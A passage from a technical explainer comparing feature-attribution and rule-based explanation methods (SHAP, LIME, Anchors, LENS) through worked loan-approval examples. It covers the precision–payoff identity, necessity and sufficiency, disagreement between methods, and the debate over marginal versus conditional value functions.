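| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

The speedup was largest for Llama, where queries took up most of the time. The rules for Llama had nearly the same precision as those from ordinary Anchors, but their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and their average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. On a second language model, Gemma-2-2B, MAnchors was 4.56 times as fast on one text dataset and 2.91 times on another. Coverage on the first dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13, nearly a quarter, a noticeable loss for a method meant to find the broadest rule.

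Yu and colleagues ran all their main comparisons with δ = 0.6. Both methods used the same setting, so the comparison is fair, but the times don't show how long either would take at δ = 0.05. A stricter test needs more samples for every rule, including the final one, and storing earlier rules saves only the rounds before the final rule.

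## How contributions and sufficient conditions relate

For the approved loan applicant, SHAP and Anchors use the same eight numbers. Fixing her permanent job gives a payoff v(S) of 0.5, and the rule "permanent job" has a precision of 0.5. The payoff of each of the other seven coalitions also equals the precision of the corresponding rule.

### Why precision equals v(S)

Suppose f outputs only 0 or 1, and f(x) = 1. Take the rule that fixes the features in S at their exact values in x.

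1. The rule's precision is the share of samples satisfying it for which the model outputs 1.
2. The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so the precision is also the model's average output on those samples.
3. If SHAP draws the absent features in the same way as Anchors, that average is v(S) by definition.

When the model's output for x is 0, precision is the share of zeros, so it equals 1 − v(S). For the refused applicant (1,0,1), holding the missed-payments feature at her value lowers v(S) to 0, so "missed payments" is an anchor with precision 1. It is also the feature with the negative attribution, −0.375.

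*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proved that v(S) and precision are both cases of the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the model gives a certain output when certain conditions hold. SHAP averages the change in this probability when a feature joins a coalition, over all coalitions. Anchors looks for a short S for which the probability reaches τ.

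LIME fits a linear model to the same outputs. If the samples are weighted equally and each yes/no feature is present half the time, the coefficient for the applicant's feature j is 2·(v({j}) − v(∅)). In this case, LIME's coefficients depend only on the payoffs of the empty coalition and of single features, while SHAP also uses larger coalitions.

The identity between precision and v(S) fails in three common situations:

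- **Value ranges.** Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns more than 40,000, and an applicant earns 42,000. Fixing her exact income gives v(S) = 1. The rule "income between 30,000 and 45,000" has a precision of only 1/3 if the sampled incomes are spread evenly over the range.
- **Probability outputs.** SHAP often averages a model's probabilities, but Anchors counts its decisions. If every sample under a rule has a probability of 0.6 and the model approves anything above 0.5, v(S) is 0.6 and the precision is 1. Applying SHAP to the yes/no decision restores the identity.
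- **Different samplers.** For the earlier review with five copies of "very", the rule {good} had a precision of 0.97 because Anchors deletes each copy separately. If SHAP removed all the copies together, v({good}) would be 0.

The placeholder used for a deleted word can affect the result. Watson and colleagues tested a film-review model that classified the usual placeholder alone as positive, so they used the word "plate" instead when examining a positive prediction.

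### A third bank

A third bank approves applicants who have a permanent job and either a clean payment record or an employer pension, or both. The applicant is again (1,1,1), and the features are again independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bank approves three of the eight possible inputs, so the average output is 0.375.

| Features fixed | v(S) = precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 1 |
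| job | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pension | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| job, record | 1 | 0.25 |
| job, pension | 1 | 0.25 |
| record, pension | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

Fixing the job adds 0.375 if it is fixed first and 0.5 if it is fixed later, which averages to 0.458 over all orders. Fixing the record adds 0.125 if it is fixed first, 0.25 if only the job was fixed before it, and nothing if the pension is already fixed. The record and the pension each average 0.083.

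| Method | Job | Record | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One anchor | included | included | not included |
| Equally good anchor | included | not included | included |

Each of these answers is correct. SHAP's attributions add up to 0.625, the gap between the applicant's output and the average. LIME's 0.75 for the job is the difference between the approval rates of samples with a job (75%) and without one (0%). Everyone who satisfies either anchor gets a loan, and no rule with wider coverage reaches τ = 0.95.

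If an applicant with the anchor "permanent job, no missed payments" missed a payment, her pension would keep the loan approved. Her clean record is therefore not necessary for approval, even though it is in the anchor. If she saw only the anchor, she might wrongly conclude that her pension made no difference.

LIME's weights don't show how many of the features are enough to guarantee a prediction. If a bank approves everyone with a permanent job, and also everyone with both a clean record and a pension, LIME again gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, even though the job alone is now enough for approval. Only the intercept changes, from −0.25 to 0. SHAP's attribution for the job falls from 0.458 to 0.208, because the average approval rate is higher, which leaves a smaller gap between it and the prediction to divide among the features.

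### Sufficiency and necessity

A condition may be sufficient for approval without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Watson and colleagues measure the necessity of a condition as the share of cases with a given output that meet the condition. These are the values for the third bank:

| Condition | Sufficiency: share approved among those who meet it | Necessity: share of those approved who meet it |
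|---|---|---|
| job | 0.75 | 1 |
| record | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| job and record | 1 | 0.67 |
| job and record, or job and pension | 1 | 1 |

"Necessary" has other meanings too. In logic, "everyone approved has a clean record" is equivalent to "everyone without a clean record is refused". But the corresponding shares differ, since two thirds of approved applicants have a clean record and three quarters of applicants without one are refused. In causal analysis, a condition is necessary if the output would have been different without it. For the applicant (1,1,1), the job is necessary in this sense, but the record is not.

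SHAP's attributions don't measure any of these directly. The record's 0.083 is an average increase in sufficiency, and a reader can't infer from it that the pension could take the record's place. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives conditions under which sufficient and necessary sets of features coincide or differ, and proposes searching for sets that balance sufficiency and necessity. In its experiments, many common explanation methods failed to identify either kind of set reliably.

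Watson and colleagues write that Anchors has no counterpart to their measure of necessity, but coverage is a near counterpart. Under the same D, a rule's necessity is its precision times its coverage, divided by the share of all cases with the output being explained. For "job and record" this is 1 · 0.25 / 0.375 = 0.67. Among rules with equal precision, the one with the greatest coverage therefore has the greatest necessity.

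Their own method, LENS, lists all the minimal conditions that reach τ and reports their combined necessity. For the third bank it would show both anchors, with a combined necessity of 1, so the applicant would learn that her record and her pension can replace each other. But LENS examines every set of features, which is impractical when there are many features.

In tests on credit applications and spam e-mails, the best set of features found by LENS was more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size from one to nine. This is unsurprising, because LENS searches for sufficient sets. A model with four yes/no features shows how SHAP's top features can be less sufficient than another set of the same size. The model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1. For an input of all ones, all four features have the same attribution, 0.141, so a chart might list x1 and x3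 first. Fixing those two gives a precision of 0.75, but fixing x1 and x2 gives 1.

In another test, Anchors missed a threshold of 0.9 on 14 of 100 credit applications, while LENS reached it on all of them. Anchors was run with δ = 0.1, which allows a failure rate of 10%. If that were its true rate, 14 or more misses would occur about one time in eight, so the test is only weak evidence that Anchors exceeded its allowed error.

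### Fits over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes attributions as local approximations of the model. In its framework, the different weights in LIME's and KernelSHAP's regressions define different neighbourhoods of the input. The framework also covers methods that use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly.

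Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For the first bank's model, f = x1·x2, every linear formula is off by at least 0.25 on some input. So even if a linear explanation is accurate near one applicant, its largest error is at least 0.25 in some neighbourhood. That neighbourhood may not matter to anyone, because the proof finds an input where the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood that includes it.

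Methods can disagree even about a linear model, to which the theorem does not apply. Suppose a bank's score is 0.01 times income in thousands plus 0.05 times years in the current job, and an applicant earns 42,000 and has held her job for two years. The gradient is 0.01 for income and 0.05 for years, so years rank first. A linear model fitted to inputs in which each value is either kept or replaced with zero gives 0.42 for income and 0.10 for years, so income ranks first. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of one more unit, while the fit measures the effect of the whole value compared with zero.

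This also makes it harder to find the best method by experiment. Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network that predicted life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and scored the method higher the less the output changed. Which methods did well depended largely on how the features were altered. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when it added random noise.

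### LIME and Anchors on text

LIME and Anchors both highlight words, but the highlighted words don't mean the same thing. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares the two methods on models simple enough that the correct answer is known. One model classified a review as positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a larger one, while Anchors returned only "good".

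Adding the other two words to "good" would only make the rule longer, because "good" already has a precision of 1 by itself. Lopardo and Garreau had instead expected the methods to highlight the same words, since all three seem important. The model has the same structure as the bank that approves everyone with a permanent job and everyone with both of the other two features.

Anchors can also omit evidence against a prediction. For a linear classifier with a coefficient of +5 for "good" and −1 for "love", LIME gave weight to both words, while Anchors returned only "good". A developer would probably want to know that "love" counts against a positive review, and only LIME would show this.

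They also ran the test described earlier on both methods, comparing each explanation with a linear model's top-ranked words. Anchors again matched poorly, with Jaccard indices of 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. LIME matched better and took less time. However, scores on this test depend on finding the words with large contributions, and Anchors searches for a small sufficient set, so its low scores don't show that the anchors were imprecise.

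### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers couldn't be compared between methods. By their standards, SHAP and LIME agree about the third bank, because both rank the job first and the other two features equal.

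Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. The results varied with the kind of data:

- **Tables.** On COMPAS, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Agreement was generally lower on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- **Text.** For a news classifier, they compared the top 11 words. In most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank.
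- **Images.** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The choice of neighbourhood explains part of the COMPAS result. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other, as in the income example. A shortage of samples can't explain the result, because KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions and the researchers ran LIME until its weights stabilised. Only one of the 15 pairs compares LIME with KernelSHAP, so the overall results mostly concern methods that need access to the model's gradients.

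*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP's and LIME's overall rankings of the features in a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but put 8 of the 28 possible pairs of those shared features in opposite orders. LIME's top feature, owning a home, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the eight shared features was 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few features. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no agreement to fairly strong agreement about the order.

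Random noise in LIME seems too small to explain differences like these. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs on the same predictions had a rank agreement of 0.944. Dividing one feature into ranges changed the rankings even less, with agreement of at least 0.986, though those comparisons used the same random samples.

Data scientists have no standard way to settle a disagreement between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would trust. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory, that it was newer, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition works poorly when the purpose is to find out whether the model does something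 unexpected.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually the wrong question, because the attributions rest on different assumptions. But two programs that compute Shapley values for the same v should give the same answer, so if they differ, at least one is inaccurate.

*Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier study of text models, also found that attribution methods mostly disagreed, and questioned using rank correlation to judge their quality. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, since LIME and SHAP both credit the refused applicant (1,0,1) for a job that makes no difference to the decision.

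### Certificates for the selected features

People often read the top features of an attribution as if they were enough to produce the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether the prediction made from a selection of features stays the same when others are added. The analyst keeps the selected features, masks all the others (by setting them to zero, for example) and records the model's prediction. The analyst then restores up to r of the masked features at random and queries the model again. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all such additions, including adding nothing, that leave the prediction unchanged.

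In one example, LIME selected patches of a photograph that were enough for a model to recognise a loggerhead turtle. Restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

A certificate needs surprisingly few queries. To estimate the stability rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the analyst needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 185, whatever the number of features or the radius. If the aim is only to show that at least 95% of additions leave the prediction unchanged, 59 are enough, provided that none of them changes it. This is the same calculation as for an anchor with τ = 0.95.

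The second test can't certify "hard" stability, although Jin and colleagues say it does. Hard stability means that no addition within the radius changes the prediction. With 50 masked features and a radius of 3, there are 20,876 possible additions, and about 1,000 of them could change the prediction without breaking the test's 5% limit.

The stability rate also doesn't show that the selected features reproduce the original prediction, because it compares the model's predictions for the restored inputs with its prediction for the masked one. Suppose an attribution at the first bank selects only the pension. The masked applicant is (0,0,1), and the bank refuses her. It still refuses her if the analyst restores either her job or her clean record, so the stability rate at radius 1 is 1. Yet the bank approved the real applicant, and it ignores pensions. The analyst needs to check separately that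 the model gives the masked input the original prediction.

If they pass that check and the radius covers all the masked features, the stability rate is a precision under sampling in which each masked feature returns independently with probability 1/2. The default text sampler of Anchors works the same way when no word is repeated. For the loan models, where masking a feature means changing it to "no", the rate equals v(S). At the third bank, the job and the record have a stability rate of 1, the same as the precision of that anchor.

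A smaller radius tests inputs that remain mostly masked. With 50 masked features and a radius of 3, about 94% of the possible additions restore exactly three features and leave 47 masked. A high stability rate at this radius doesn't guarantee that the prediction would stay the same if those 47 features took values from other real cases.

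## What happens when features depend on one another

The calculations so far have treated the loan applicant's features as independent, which real features rarely are. Suppose instead that half of applicants have both a permanent job and an employer pension, and the other half have neither. Half of applicants still have a clean payment record, independently of the other two features. The first bank's model is still f(x) = x1 · x2, and the approved applicant is still (1,1,1).

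Only four of the eight possible rows now occur in real life.

| x1: permanent job | x2: no missed payments | x3: employer pension | Share of applicants | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

LIME's sampler for tables draws each feature separately, so it still produces all eight rows equally often. Half of its samples have a job without a pension or a pension without a job, although no such applicant exists. The model returns an output for these samples too, so LIME's weights stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when all samples count equally.

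Sampling only real applicants would make the job and pension columns identical, so least squares could determine only the sum of their weights, which is 0.5. Weights of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 3 and −2.5 would fit equally well. Adding a small ridge penalty would make each weight about 0.25, because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the total is split equally.

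### Two ways to fill in the absent features

SHAP has the same difficulty, because v(S) depends on how the analyst draws the features outside S. Write X for a random applicant, X_S for her features in S and X_R for the rest. The two usual definitions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal value function keeps the values of the features in S and takes the rest from any applicant. The conditional value function takes the rest only from applicants who share the kept values. Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional one observational.

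For the coalition that contains only the pension, the marginal version gives a pension to random applicants, half of whom have no permanent job, and the bank approves a quarter of the resulting cases. The conditional version uses only people who really have a pension. They all have permanent jobs and half have clean records, so the bank approves half of them.

| Features fixed | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
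|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pension | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| job, record | 1 | 1 |
| job, pension | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| record, pension | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The marginal column is the same as before, so marginal SHAP still gives the job 0.375, the record 0.375 and the pension 0. In the conditional column, the pension adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when only the record came before it. Those gains have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the pension gets 0.167. The job also gets 0.167, and the record gets 0.417. Both sets of values add up to 0.75, but conditional SHAP gives some credit to the pension even though the model doesn't use it.

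The size of this credit depends on how often the pension and the job match. If they match for a share m of applicants, and each remains as common as before, the pension's conditional attribution is (2m − 1)/6. This is 0.133 for a 90% match and 0 for a 50% match, where the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only under independence.

Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the bank left pensions out of the explanation, the job and the record would get 0.375 each, even though every decision stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found this effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received credit even though the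 model didn't use it, and the other features became relatively less important.

### Two banks that make the same decisions

A competitor, the pension bank, approves applicants with a clean record and an employer pension and never looks at their jobs. Its model is x2 · x3. Everyone with a pension has a permanent job and vice versa, so the two banks make the same decision about every real applicant.

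| Model | Value function | Job | Record | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, x1 · x2 | marginal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Pension bank, x2 · x3 | marginal | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| First bank, x1 · x2 | conditional | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Pension bank, x2 · x3 | conditional | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the banks' models because it averages only over real applicants. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) states that this holds for any two models that agree on the data. Marginal SHAP does distinguish the banks' models, but only by using their outputs for people who don't exist.

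The two banks show why an explanation can't both use only realistic inputs and give no credit to features that the model ignores. An explainer that queries only real applicants gets the same answers from both banks, so it must give both the same attributions. The first bank ignores the pension and the pension bank ignores the job, so both features must get zero at both banks. Local accuracy then assigns the whole 0.75 to the payment record. The job would get no credit even at the first bank, which refuses everyone without one. Choosing a value function therefore means choosing which of the two requirements to give up.

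### Why the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the choice

Shapley's theorem leaves the choice of v open. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list several published methods that all use the Shapley value but differ in how they use the model and the data. The methods give such different results that Sundararajan and Najmi call Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models.

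Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection is that people read the theorem's conditions as guarantees about f, when they apply to v. One of Shapley's conditions gives zero to a player who never adds anything. In the conditional game the pension does add something, so its 0.167 is consistent with that condition. Sundararajan and Najmi want the condition to apply to the model itself, so that a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the output. Conditional SHAP doesn't satisfy this version. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and conditional SHAP gave credit to all ten recorded features, although the model used only three.

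It can also make a helpful feature look harmful. In one of their examples, rephrased here as a credit score, a permanent job is worth 100 points and a phone number on file is worth 1. Three kinds of applicants are equally common: those with both, those with only a job, and those with only a phone number. An applicant with both gets −7.9 for her phone number, while an applicant with only a job gets +16.1 for not having one. This happens because everyone without a phone number has a job. The +16.1 makes sense as a statement about what the missing phone number implies, but a reader could easily conclude that the bank penalises phone numbers.

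Another of their objections is less convincing. They report that the conditional attributions for a sum of two models may differ from the sum of the attributions for each. In their example, one model uses only y and the other only x, and they explain each model with only the feature it uses. If both features are listed for all three models, the attributions do add up, with y getting 11.25 in one model, 2 in the other and 13.25 in the combined model. The discrepancy comes from changing the list of features, which does affect conditional SHAP.

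Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with the values of one chosen comparison case. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of conditions stated for f. Marginal SHAP is the average of Baseline Shapley over comparison cases drawn from the data. A single comparison case can be useful if it shares, say, the applicant's age, since the explanation then covers only things she might change. But using a single case doesn't avoid impossible applicants, since comparing (1,1,1) with (0,0,0) still requires the model's output for someone with a job and no pension.

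### The case for marginal draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal choice with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

1. The explanation should describe how the model's inputs affect its output.
2. A model's inputs are distinct from the properties of the person they describe. An analyst can enter "no pension" into the program without doing anything to the applicant's job.
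3. Setting an input by hand therefore reveals nothing about the other inputs, and they keep the joint distribution they had before.
4. The average output after setting the inputs in S by hand is the marginal v(S).

The argument relies only on the fact that the program computes its output from its inputs, so it requires no theory of how jobs, pensions and repayment affect one another. Conditioning measures something different, because learning that an applicant has a pension also changes what we should expect about her job.

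Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) conditionally in 2017, then assumed that features were independent so that their software could approximate it with marginal draws, which are much easier to obtain. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is itself the right quantity. They wrote partly to discourage others from changing the software to estimate the conditional version more accurately.

Janzing and colleagues also reject Sundararajan and Najmi's objection that two features can play identical roles in a model and still get different attributions. Suppose the features were independent, 80% of applicants had a permanent job, and half had a clean record. For the first bank's approval of (1,1,1), the attributions would then be 0.15 for the job and 0.45 for the record. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the more unusual value explains more of the difference from the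 average.

The loan example gives a practical argument for marginal SHAP. Both banks refuse an applicant with a clean record but no job and no pension, (0,1,0), and conditional SHAP gives the job and the pension −0.167 each at both banks. If a new law then gives temporary workers an employer pension, she becomes (0,1,1), a combination that used to be impossible. The pension bank will now approve her, but the first bank will still refuse her. Marginal SHAP showed this difference before the law changed, giving −0.375 to the job at the first bank and −0.375 to the pension at the pension bank. Unrealistic inputs may also become ordinary after applicants learn what the bank rewards.

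The argument's second premise is its weakest. Analysts can enter any combination of feature values, but the model's prediction may not be meaningful.

### The case for conditional draws

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to be the best estimate of the prediction that someone could make knowing only the values in S. If "best" means having the smallest average squared error, that estimate is the average prediction over cases that share those values. Someone who knows only that an applicant has a pension should put the applicant's chance of approval at 0.5. The marginal figure of 0.25 would be a poor estimate because it includes pension holders with no permanent job.

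Frye and colleagues add that models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. If the training data include no applicants with a job and no pension, nothing in the data constrains how the model scores them. For instance, the score x1·x2 + 2·(x1 − x3) agrees with the first bank on every real applicant, because x1 and x3 are always equal. Its marginal attributions for (1,1,1) are 1.375 for the job, 0.375 for the record and −1 for the pension, which add up to 0.75. They correctly describe how this formula treats its inputs, but the term 2·(x1 − x3) affects no real decision. Because marginal explanations rely on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, someone who controls a model can deliberately make its explanations misleading while barely changing its real decisions.

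The two sides draw opposite conclusions about discrimination audits. Suppose a model never reads an applicant's sex but relies on other columns that reveal it. Sundararajan and Najmi would regard a conditional attribution to sex as a false alarm, since the model isn't sensitive to that column, while Frye and colleagues would say that a marginal attribution of zero fails to warn of the problem. Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution for sex was zero for only one of them, while the conditional attributions were similar for both. Chen and colleagues also think conditional values can help find such indirect reliance, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can find it too.

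Frye and colleagues also tested the two versions on artificial data where they knew why each outlier was unusual. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. They then used both versions to explain the predictions of a model that detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often at every noise level.

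The marginal errors arose because combining values from different cases breaks the correlations that the model checks, so the sampling used to explain one outlier created new ones. This is strong evidence about models that detect unusual combinations. But the test favoured conditional SHAP, because Frye and colleagues had generated the data and could draw from the exact conditional distributions, which analysts with real data have to estimate.

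Their other argument is about very accurate models. If f gives the true probability of an outcome, the conditional v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S, so the attributions describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. To check this, they trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The features that improved accuracy most in the retrained models also had the largest conditional attributions in the original model.

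### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think that both value functions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. Marginal attributions are true to the model, and conditional ones are true to the data. They illustrate each with an experiment.

The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained on Lending Club data to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by their attributions, and up to ten of them were set, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking sometimes selected features that barely affected the model.

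The biology experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit across each correlated group.

Both results were fairly predictable. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is exactly how much the score changes when a feature is set to its average and the others are left alone. The loan experiment measured this change. The attribution doesn't show how a real applicant could improve her chances, because someone who finds a permanent job may also get a pension. In the biology experiment, a method scored better for finding genes that matter in the world, including those the model left out.

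The biologist could also change the model, which may be easier than estimating conditional distributions. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, so marginal SHAP could divide credit among them too.

Not everyone accepts this compromise. According to Chen and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) suggests that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values in this way. The example of the two banks is a good argument for that view. A customer might reasonably ask both which facts the bank uses and how it treats real people like her, and no single list of attributions answers both questions. Chen and colleagues reply that each list is meaningful in its proper context. That seems right for an analyst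 who knows which question she is asking, but readers of a chart labelled only "SHAP values" can't tell which question it answers.

### The cost of estimating conditional distributions

Marginal draws are easy to make, since any row of data can supply the absent values. Conditional draws require a different distribution for each of the 2ᴹ coalitions. The obvious method is to average over the rows that match the applicant on the kept features, but few rows match when many features are kept. Among 10,000 applicants with independent, evenly split yes/no features, the expected number of matches is about ten on ten features and about 0.01 on twenty.

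Exact matching fails for measurements that never repeat. If every one of an applicant's values, including her income and age, is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only her own row. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole gap between her prediction and the average, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten features' attributions equal in this way. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions they computed then changed with the definition of "nearby".

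Aas and colleagues developed several ways around the shortage of matching rows:

- **A normal distribution.** If the features jointly follow a bell curve, a formula gives the distribution of the absent ones. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.8 and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on the first, the second has an expected value 0.8 standard deviations above its average and a spread of 0.6.
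- **A Gaussian copula.** This keeps the observed shape of each feature's distribution and uses the normal formula only for the dependence between features.
- **Similar rows.** Each training row gets the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant on the kept features. The estimate of v(S) is a weighted average of the model's outputs when those rows supply the absent values.
- **A combination.** The program uses similar rows when S has at most three features and the normal distribution or the copula for larger coalitions, where close matches are rare.

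Estimates from similar rows depend heavily on the width σ. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which gives ordinary marginal KernelSHAP, while a very small σ makes the estimates noisy because they rely on only a handful of rows.

They tested these methods on simulated data so they could compute the correct conditional attributions. In the hardest test, ten features had skewed distributions with many extreme values, and the outcome was noise plus a sum of step functions of nine of them. They trained boosted trees on 2,000 cases, explained 100 new predictions, and repeated this ten times with fresh data. Every estimator they compared with KernelSHAP could use at most 1,000 training samples per coalition.

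| Method | Average absolute error per attribution |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with marginal draws | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows and copula | 0.236 |
| Similar rows and normal distribution | 0.199 |

The best combination had about a sixth of KernelSHAP's error. In a simpler test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all the other methods once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. TreeSHAP did no better than KernelSHAP in the table, although some people had expected it to account for dependence. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly follows the marginal version. In the loan example, the pension would get an attribution of zero if the tree split only on the job and the record.

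These errors measure the distance from conditional attributions, so they aren't evidence that conditional attributions are the right target. Janzing and colleagues ran the reverse test. They used linear models, treated each feature's coefficient times its difference from the average as the true attribution, and found larger errors for the conditional method. But that product is the marginal attribution, so their test isn't evidence that marginal attributions are the right target either.

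The choice makes a practical difference. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, their combined method attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to a group of related features, while KernelSHAP attributed the largest decrease to the same group. They trust their own result more because of the simulations, but the true attributions for this model are unknown.

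The slowest step in their approach is choosing σ separately for different coalitions. They report that with a fixed σ, the combined method takes as long as ordinary KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues give a faster method for linear models with normally distributed features. It does the heavy computation once and reuses the result for every applicant, but that computation grows with M³·2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. For 30 features this is about 29 trillion steps, so models with many features need sampling.

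Frye and colleagues proposed two methods for larger datasets. One trains a generative model that fills in the missing features with values that fit the kept ones. The other trains a model to estimate v(S) directly, without generating any inputs. This works because a model trained to minimise squared error while seeing only some of the features approximates the conditional average. They describe direct estimation as more accurate and stable than the generative method, but less flexible. With either method, the explanation of the black-box model depends on the quality of a second model, whose errors aren't visible in the attributions.

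### How Anchors fills in tables and text

Anchors can also use either conditional or marginal sampling. At the first bank, the rule "no missed payments and an employer pension" has precision 1 under conditional sampling, because everyone with a pension also has a permanent job. Under marginal sampling, the program also assigns pensions to people without one, and the precision falls to 0.5. These are the two values of v(S) when S contains the payment record and the pension. Under conditional sampling, the rule with the pension is therefore as good an anchor for the approval as the rule with the job, and the user may see the pension rule even though the bank ignores pensions.

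Marginal sampling can cause a more serious error. Suppose 5% of people have a permanent job, 80% of those workers have an employer pension, and nobody else has one. A scheme pays a subsidy to people with a permanent job and no employer pension. To explain one such payment, the program tests the rule "permanent job". Marginal sampling draws pension status without regard to job status, and only 4% of people have a pension, so the rule gets a precision of 0.96 and passes at τ = 0.95. But only 20% of real people with a permanent job get the subsidy. The statistical guarantee holds for the sampled cases but is badly wrong for the people a reader would apply the rule to.

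The 2018 paper on Anchors has elements of both the conditional and marginal versions. Ribeiro and colleagues define precision with D(z|A), the distribution of inputs given that the rule A applies, which suggests a conditional draw. For tables, however, they sample whole rows, which keeps the remaining features consistent with one another but not necessarily with the fixed ones, so the draw appears to be marginal.

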